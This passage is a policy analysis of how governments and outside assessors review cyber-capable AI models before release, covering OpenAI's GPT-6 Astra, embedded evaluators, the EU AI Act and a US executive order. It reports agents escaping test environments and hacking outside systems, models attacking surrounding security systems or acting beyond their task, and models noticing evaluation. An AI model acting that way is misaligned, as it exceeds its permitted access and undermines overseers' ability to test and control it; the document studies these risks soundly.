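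The reliability of such a review depends on the assessor's access and independence. An assessor who sees only what the developer hands over can check the developer's reasoning but may not notice a missing test. One who relies on the developer for money or future access may hesitate to criticise it. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to play down its dangers, but may also want to advertise its skill. DeepSeek's own results made its V4 Pro look closer to the best American models than CAISI's tests did, so an official relying on DeepSeek's results could have raised a false alarm.

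### Thresholds that developers write themselves

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

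These scores measure what companies had written down, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. But vagueness is a serious problem for a reviewer, because if a company writes only that it "may consider" pausing development, no evidence could show that it had broken its commitment. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them, but Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

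Cyber thresholds also differ between companies. According to a February 2026 comparison by the Frontier Model Forum, Meta's first threshold is an attack, automated from start to finish, on a company network that follows best security practice. Amazon asks whether a model would materially help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. The same test results could cross one threshold and not the other. Several companies refer to well-protected targets, but the Forum finds little agreement on what counts as good protection.

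### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which concerns hardened (strongly protected) systems, by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

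OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert advice. It had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing.

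On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold and published its safeguards plan. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. Some of the disruption to training came from a separate incident, in which agents running a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it tightened security.

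In expert-led tests, Astra combined flaws in a hardened browser so that opening a file let it escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain such attacks, and run commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

The safeguards plan addressed malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring that could stop a task, and initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It expected these measures to interrupt some legitimate work. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after publishing the plan, and held back fuller details of its tests until the system card at launch. Anyone relying on public documents had almost no time to examine the evidence before release.

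OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the evidence and decided that the safeguards were good enough. So far, UK AISI's later tests on Zero Energy support its "Critical" rating of Astra's capability. Its evidence about how Astra behaves warrants more caution. OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks alongside decoy targets, to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. In UK AISI's simulations, however, Astra attempted attacks beyond its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

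Both results may be accurate, because the scenarios differed. But an official who read only OpenAI's account would have concluded that Astra was much less likely than its predecessor to exceed its instructions.

### Irregular's outside assessment

OpenAI also worked with Irregular, which tested Astra on its own sets of challenges. The largest set, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges that use current, commercially available software and hardware with no planted flaws. A model may have to discover a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic set-up. Astra solved 86 of the challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

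| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's difficulty levels are predictions and only a rough guide, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. On CyScenarioBench, which tests long, multi-stage attacks, Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

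Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Differences in set-up may partly explain why only OpenAI's experts saw it succeed against hardened targets. Astra exploited a browser flaw in Irregular's tests, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so the exploit alone would not have given an attacker full control under ordinary settings. A reviewer with both reports would need to compare the targets and protections before deciding whether the model met OpenAI's definition.

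Irregular's report does not give the dates of its work or the token limits it used, so it is little help in estimating how long such an assessment takes. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. That may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to investigate an unexpected result.

### Assessors who work inside the developer

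Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model comes too late to catch some dangers. A model can do harm while staff use it internally, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot see by testing the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Apollo assessed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October, the model misbehaved less than its predecessors but more often said that it might be under evaluation, so Apollo had less confidence in the improvement.

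Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace and could require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions.

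OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations. Apollo and METR examine how models behave, Transluce examines OpenAI's tests of that behaviour, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for their own organisations.

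| Assessor and developer | What the assessor can examine | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Internal tools and non-public information, with employee-like access | METR publishes its conclusions. Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did so |
| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two public reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
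| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | A handful of models, some of OpenAI's alignment tests and many records of earlier runs | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
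| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some of them |

All four assessments at OpenAI concern alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) or the systems that monitor the model. None measures cyber capability, and the assessors do not act for a government. But officials who want to rely on outside auditors would have to settle the same questions about access and publication.

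In its first major report under Anthropic's arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions, and its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December. White refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers, but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

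Under Transluce's agreement, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings. This lets someone other than the company's managers see them, but it does not give a government access.

OpenAI's terms fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he also spoke of employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally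 confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can publicly explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. These disclosures let readers see which conclusions rest on less evidence than the assessor wanted, though they don't supply the missing evidence.

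The way outside assessors are funded can also affect their independence. METR is funded by donations, though developers give it access and tokens. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a more commercial arrangement, in which Anthropic and the consulting company each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in the industry's success. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

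Even an independent assessor may have to wait before publishing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists allowing time to fix problems among the principles OpenAI wants assessors to follow. The delay protects users when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit. But officials may not hear about the weakness until after the release, unless the assessor is allowed to tell them privately.

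### Outside auditors in the United States

In September 2026, companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

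Under these deadlines, the auditors may start a month before they have a common standard to audit against. An audit of controls would also differ from a capability test, because an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own procedure for testing a model even if the tests were too easy to reveal what the model could do.

### What European law requires

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including how they tested the model and what they found, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must test their models, including with adversarial methods, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious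 incidents.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed and which includes large-scale cyberattacks among the risks that signatories must assess. As Stelling and colleagues note, signatories must also supply their safety frameworks to the AI Office. Several deadlines matter for a cyber-capable model:

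| Event | What the developer sends | Deadline | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model meets the systemic-risk condition, or the developer learns that it will | A notification to the Commission | Two weeks | AI Act |
| Launch in the EU | A report on the model's risks and safeguards | By launch, or up to 15 working days later if the developer has sent an interim report | Code of Practice |
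| The model is involved in serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | A first incident report | Two days | Code of Practice |
| The model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | A first incident report | Five days | Code of Practice |

The AI Office may therefore know that a model is coming well before launch but receive the full report on launch day or three weeks later. The Act does not require the developer to wait for approval. If the report wrongly clears the model, officials will probably find out after customers already have it. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, except when a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

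Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and if they are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the developer's programming interface, or to the source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

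How far these powers apply before release is disputed. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models after the companies' agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. Some lawyers argue that the exclusion puts such testing outside the law.

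The Act's text supports two arguments against that reading. The first is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an escape well. The second argument, which may be stronger, is that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the lawyers who favour the exclusion are right, the AI Office has the least power at the stage when a review could still prevent a dangerous release.

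The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month.

### China's filing rules

China requires a review before some AI services reach the public, but its published tests mainly cover the content of a model's answers. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), providers of services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials have 30 working days to process the algorithm filing once they receive a complete application.

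TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, explains how to assess a service. It lists 31 risks, including prohibited political content, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable in a manual check of at least 1,000 of these questions. The provider must also show that the model refuses the questions it should refuse without refusing too many ordinary ones. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard with a similar approach, came into force in November 2025.

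Neither document contains a test of whether a model can find software flaws, write exploits or attack a network. TC260-003 mentions the risk that people could use AI to write malware but sets no capability threshold for it. A model could therefore pass the published tests and still be highly capable of cyberattacks. The 2023 measures also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering a service to the public in mainland China, so a developer that only publishes a model's weights may not have to file.

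## Early government access and the classified threshold in the United States

China and the European Union place legal duties on AI developers, but the US federal government depends mainly on developers' consent to examine a model before release. It gets that consent through agreements with CAISI and, since summer 2026, through a separate framework for the most cyber-capable models.

### The agreements with CAISI

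The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards.

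The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. NIST says evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI is a small unit, so it probably needs the evaluators' knowledge of how attackers work.

In its announcement, NIST lists the purposes as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements, and keeping the government informed about AI capabilities and international competition. It mentions no deadline for finishing a review and no power to delay a release, so a developer could presumably release a model while CAISI was still testing it.

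Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber policy official, warned in response to the May agreements that a capability test is only as good as its assumptions about attackers. He advised CAISI to "define, and publish, what it's testing for", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Four weeks later, President Trump signed an order that classified the government's cyber benchmarking.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

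The order of 2 June 2026 gave three departments 60 days to design the new arrangements. They were the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had only to be consulted. The Federal Register text sets out four steps:

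1. The agencies develop and maintain a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials. A developer can ask about a model that is still under development.
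3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The government has to accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

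The second step is ambiguous. The order directs the agencies to set the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, a phrase that could refer to the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) interprets the phrase as the decision about which models qualify.

The order also has no rule for retesting a model that improves after the NSA has judged it, so the version that goes on sale may exceed the threshold even if an earlier checkpoint did not.

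A final clause rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order could not lawfully have imposed licensing anyway, because the administration would have needed to invoke an existing statute, which the order does not do, or get a new law from Congress.

The order contains little about what the government should do with a model during the 30 days. John Thickstun, a Cornell University computer scientist quoted in Insurance Journal, compared the arrangement to telling a software company about a flaw before making it public. The company can use that time to fix the flaw, but Thickstun could not see what the government would do with early access to a model.

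Section 2 of the order suggests a use for early access. It creates a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Officials could use a new model to look for flaws before its release helps others find them, but the order does not require them to.

### What the 30 days come before

McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), a law firm's summary, correctly places the 30 days before release to trusted partners, not before public release. The public release comes later still, and the order limits the length of only one stage:

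| Stage | Who decides | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether the model is covered | NSA director, after consultation | None |
| Government access | Developer, which takes part voluntarily | Up to 30 days |
| Use by trusted partners | Developer and government choose the partners together | None |
| Public release | Developer | None |

Suppose a developer plans to release a model publicly on 1 December, after two weeks of use by trusted partners. The partners would get it on 17 November, and a full 30 days of government access would begin on 18 October, 44 days before the public release. The NSA would also need time before that to decide whether the model was covered.

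The 30 days are also a maximum. A developer that offered the government three days would still be within the wording of the order.

Because the review comes before the partners' access, its findings can still affect which organisations get the model and with what safeguards.

### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft of the order asked for access to models 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign an order in late May but cancelled at the last minute. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of it, without saying which, and feared that it would weaken the United States in its competition with China. Insurance Journal reports that David Sacks, his former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had personally told Trump that he objected to the 90-day period, among other points.

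The rest of the text seems to have changed little. A commentator quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* compared the signed order with a leaked draft and found only one major difference, the shorter window. The commentator, who opposed the order, called this change a very small concession, while Sacks called it "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases.

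Sacks's claim holds if a developer has a version ready for testing 30 days before its partners need the model. But developers often keep improving a model until shortly before launch, so the government might test an earlier checkpoint. If officials insisted on testing the finished version for the full 30 days, the developer would have to delay the release.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete but has not published it. Constantin reports that only the framework's benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official who announced the framework's completion gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results.

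Accounts differ on how much of the framework the companies had seen. Constantin writes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Both could be right if the companies saw a draft but not the final text. Semafor also reports that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, CAISI's earlier work may be the best public guide to it.

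Companies outside the briefing knew less about the review. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the White House largely left out open-source developers. A small company cannot sensibly decide whether to volunteer for a process whose terms it has not read, or prepare for the tests as well as a competitor that has discussed them with officials.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In mid-September the government released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement about further documents that month. But in early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to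 Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that were still unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has a copy, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the reliability of reviews in Britain as well as America, because UK AISI can test an American model before release only if the developer is free to provide it.

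### Use on later models

The order does not require officials to announce which models they have designated, so outsiders depend largely on developers and the press for this information. OpenAI disclosed that it had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but that was in June, before the framework was complete. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes the process in the first eight weeks after the order as informal, without published criteria or defined timelines.

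GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability, would be a natural candidate for the new process. Rozen reports that Sam Altman visited the White House in late July to discuss the tests and OpenAI's upcoming models. A full 30 days of government access before Astra's release on 3 September would have had to begin by 4 August, the day of the White House briefing. The dates allow for such a review but don't show that one took place.

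### CAISI after the order

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story as a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees.

In a letter released on 30 June, Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that its findings help companies that build models or tests. He also credited the centre with showing publicly how leading Chinese models compare with American ones (*CAISI Letter*, 2026).

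CAISI published again in July, with assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the pause was either temporary or limited to some kinds of report. By November, ABC News was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI continued testing, and in October *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) described it as the administration's main body for evaluating models, although the order gives the formal decision to the NSA. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) carries an Associated Press report that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If political officials can influence a test before its results are final, they could push the verdict in either direction, and without a public report outsiders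 could not compare the verdict with the scores.

### Chinese models

The order refers to "AI developers" without mentioning nationality, but the system works only for developers that volunteer. Rozen describes the tests as meant for the most advanced American models. A Chinese company has little reason to give an American intelligence agency an unreleased model, so CAISI has had to test Chinese models with roughly the same access as the public.

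The government has less time and weaker evidence when it can test a model only after its hosted launch. CAISI and UK AISI had only 11 days between the hosted launch of Kimi K3 and the date set for publishing its weights, and they could not run all their cyber tests. An American developer in the voluntary framework could give the government 30 days of access to a model with its safeguards off, before any partner had it.

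The government also has no say in who first uses a Chinese model or when the developer publishes its weights. If the government finds that the model is dangerous, it can warn defenders, but too late to give them the head start that the order's trusted partners are supposed to have.

### The case for a secret test

The clearest benefit of keeping test questions secret is that developers cannot train their models on them. Results from other tests support this. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on newly disclosed flaws than on the public ExploitBench, although differences in scoring may explain part of the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro also looked weaker in CAISI's tests, some of them non-public, than in DeepSeek's own results.

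Keeping the threshold secret may also prevent developers from gaming the review. A developer that knew the threshold could adjust a model, or the version it submitted, to score just below it. This protection weakens with each review, because the developer learns whether that model falls above or below the threshold. A company that submits many models will eventually have a fair idea of where the threshold is.

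Publication could also help attackers. If a test uses flaws that software companies have not yet fixed, its tasks amount to a list of targets. Detailed results could reveal which defences a model gets past most reliably. Classification lets the NSA include what it knows about real attacks and weaknesses in government systems, which it could not put in a public test. Brianna Rosen, a research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), welcomed the classified benchmarks as part of a more systematic approach to security risks.

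These are good reasons for hiding the test questions and some of the results, but weaker reasons for hiding the rules. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but points out that American export controls have long combined secret assessment methods with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how the government did its tests. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation is a closer precedent, since the centre used non-public tests and published the scores.

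AI capability is harder to reduce to a public number than key length. De Mooy considers a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training, which an earlier federal rule set at 10²⁶ operations. Developers know before training how much computing they will use, but more efficient methods can produce a dangerous model with less, and further training can add skills without crossing the threshold. She would use such a threshold only to decide which models need a closer look. Officials could also publish the kinds of cyber skill that lead to designation while keeping the tests and exact scores secret.

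### The case against

Readers know about mistakes in published tests because the testers reported them. OpenAI reported a faulty grader in SEC-Bench Pro, and UK AISI disclosed a setup error on Zero Energy. A classified benchmark can have the same faults, but outside researchers can't point out any that the NSA overlooks.

Such a mistake could lead to a false clearance if the grader misses successful attacks or the threshold is too high, or to a false alarm if a test accidentally gives models an advantage. Saturation would also be hard to see from outside, although the order tells the agencies to maintain the benchmark, so they are expected to update it.

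Outside checks matter more when a field has few agreed methods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* finds "no settled science of frontier assessment" and warns that results often have unreported uncertainty. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption, along with mistakes that more openness could prevent.

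Even the developer may be unable to check a verdict, because the order lets officials decide how much of an assessment to share with developers. The commentator in the LessWrong post notes that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so the engineers who know best how to get good performance from a model may never learn which tools or token budget the NSA used.

Secrecy about the threshold can also cause delays. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets it. A company that learns late that its model is covered must either postpone the launch or give the government less than 30 days of access. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict before training ends whether a model will be covered.

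Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that reviews of drugs, vehicle safety and environmental permits use some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can later examine. Cyber-capable models are only partly comparable, because publishing how a car failed a crash test does not help anyone cause a crash, while publishing details of a model's cyber capabilities could help attackers.

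De Mooy proposes that the government publish, at a minimum, yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and what it decided, none of which would reveal test content. She also wants written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal to another authority. The yearly figures would show how fast the reviews are, which outsiders cannot now measure, but not how often they are wrong. Appeals could expose individual errors, particularly false alarms, since no developer will appeal against a false clearance.

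### Assessors from federally funded research centres

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a policy paper by Mingyan (Iris) Liu that the Federation of American Scientists published on 9 October 2026, focuses on the NSA's double role. Liu reads the order as letting the agency's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. She argues that without outside validation, nobody with the necessary expertise can catch errors.

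The order's text partly supports this objection. Three departments develop the benchmark together, and the director must consult other officials before deciding, so the NSA does not act entirely alone. But they all belong to the same administration, and the order does not give any of them a veto or require an independent check of the results.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are research organisations that work for government agencies under long-term agreements. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities and have done AI and cybersecurity work for the agencies concerned. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers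 they would assess.

Government officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Liu takes this division of labour from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and agencies decide whether to authorise it.

She concedes that adding an assessor between the developers and the deciding agencies takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and facilities. The delay would depend on what the centres assessed. They could check the benchmark, its graders and its threshold before any model arrived, without using any of the 30 days. They would have to check the verdict on each model during the review or extend the review. An assessment as long as METR's four-week study of AI agents would take almost all of the 30 days.

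The centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. They may be well placed to find a faulty grader or an unrealistic token limit, but less willing to criticise the NSA publicly. If their reports were classified, the public would also have to trust that officials had acted on them.

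The order gives no eligibility criteria for trusted partners. Liu's second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and CISA. These would be easier to make public, because a rule about which hospitals or utilities qualify doesn't reveal how the government tests models.

### The senators' letters

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 13 October asking for a larger federal role in testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They want CAISI to have the money and expertise to keep pace with new models, and they want the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently for serious national security risks. Qualified outside testers would add to this work.

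Johnson reports that the proposed tests would cover cyber capability, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts by models to escape their test environments. The senators would also open testing to universities and private companies. According to Johnson, AI companies and auditors they choose now do almost all testing. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in September that his organisation had investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation, and that nondisclosure agreements limited what its researchers could discuss.

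With more testers, someone would be more likely to notice a capability that others had missed, and two teams using different methods could check each other's results without seeing the NSA's benchmark. But every organisation with an unprotected copy of a dangerous model is another place someone could steal it from, and the developer would have to support several sets of tests within the same few weeks.

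The two senators wrote again on 17 November, this time about defence. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) quotes the senators' warning that testing and installing patches "can take weeks or months" across connected systems. Early access lets officials find flaws before attackers have the same model, but 30 days may be too short for the owners of those systems to fix the flaws.

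## Release in stages to selected users

Under staged access, a developer releases a model to selected users first and to everyone later. The first stage can last weeks or months, so it can give the owners of vulnerable software more time to fix it than a government test alone would.

A capability test produces a single prediction of what people could do with a model. Staged access instead relies on observing a small number of real users, and the developer can tighten the safeguards or stop before the next stage. This is a government review, rather than a precaution by the developer, only if officials or someone acting for them examine what happens and can influence the next step.

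The developer may choose the early users alone, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, or with a government, as Executive Order 14409 describes for trusted partners. Some restrictions stay in place after the general release. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol to anyone, for example, but only approved users get a version that refuses less cyber work. Access to that version isn't a release stage, because OpenAI doesn't plan to open it to everyone.

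| Programme | Who chose the users | Number of users | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Anthropic at first, later in collaboration with the US government | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | From 7 April; a lasting tier since October |
| GPT-5.6 preview (OpenAI) | OpenAI and the US government | About 20 organisations | 26 June to 9 July |
| Daybreak (OpenAI) | OpenAI | Not published | Present tiers since 10 August, with no end date |

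### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began the project on 7 April with 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations. It offered them up to $100 million in credits to use Mythos Preview and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the selection rule in general terms. Partners had to be organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

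In the same announcement, Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. One week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that it considered sufficient. The restricted stage for models of this class had lasted nine weeks, and Anthropic alone had decided when to end it. Three days after the public release, the Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

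The less restricted models never reached the general public. In October, Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and said Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access tier. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that this newer model is also available only to vetted organisations.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The White House's cyber and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that the request was made because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its "Critical" threshold because the model found flaws in two browsers but did not build a complete working exploit by itself.

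The preview began on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports around 20 participants. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation, but TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration approved customers case by case.

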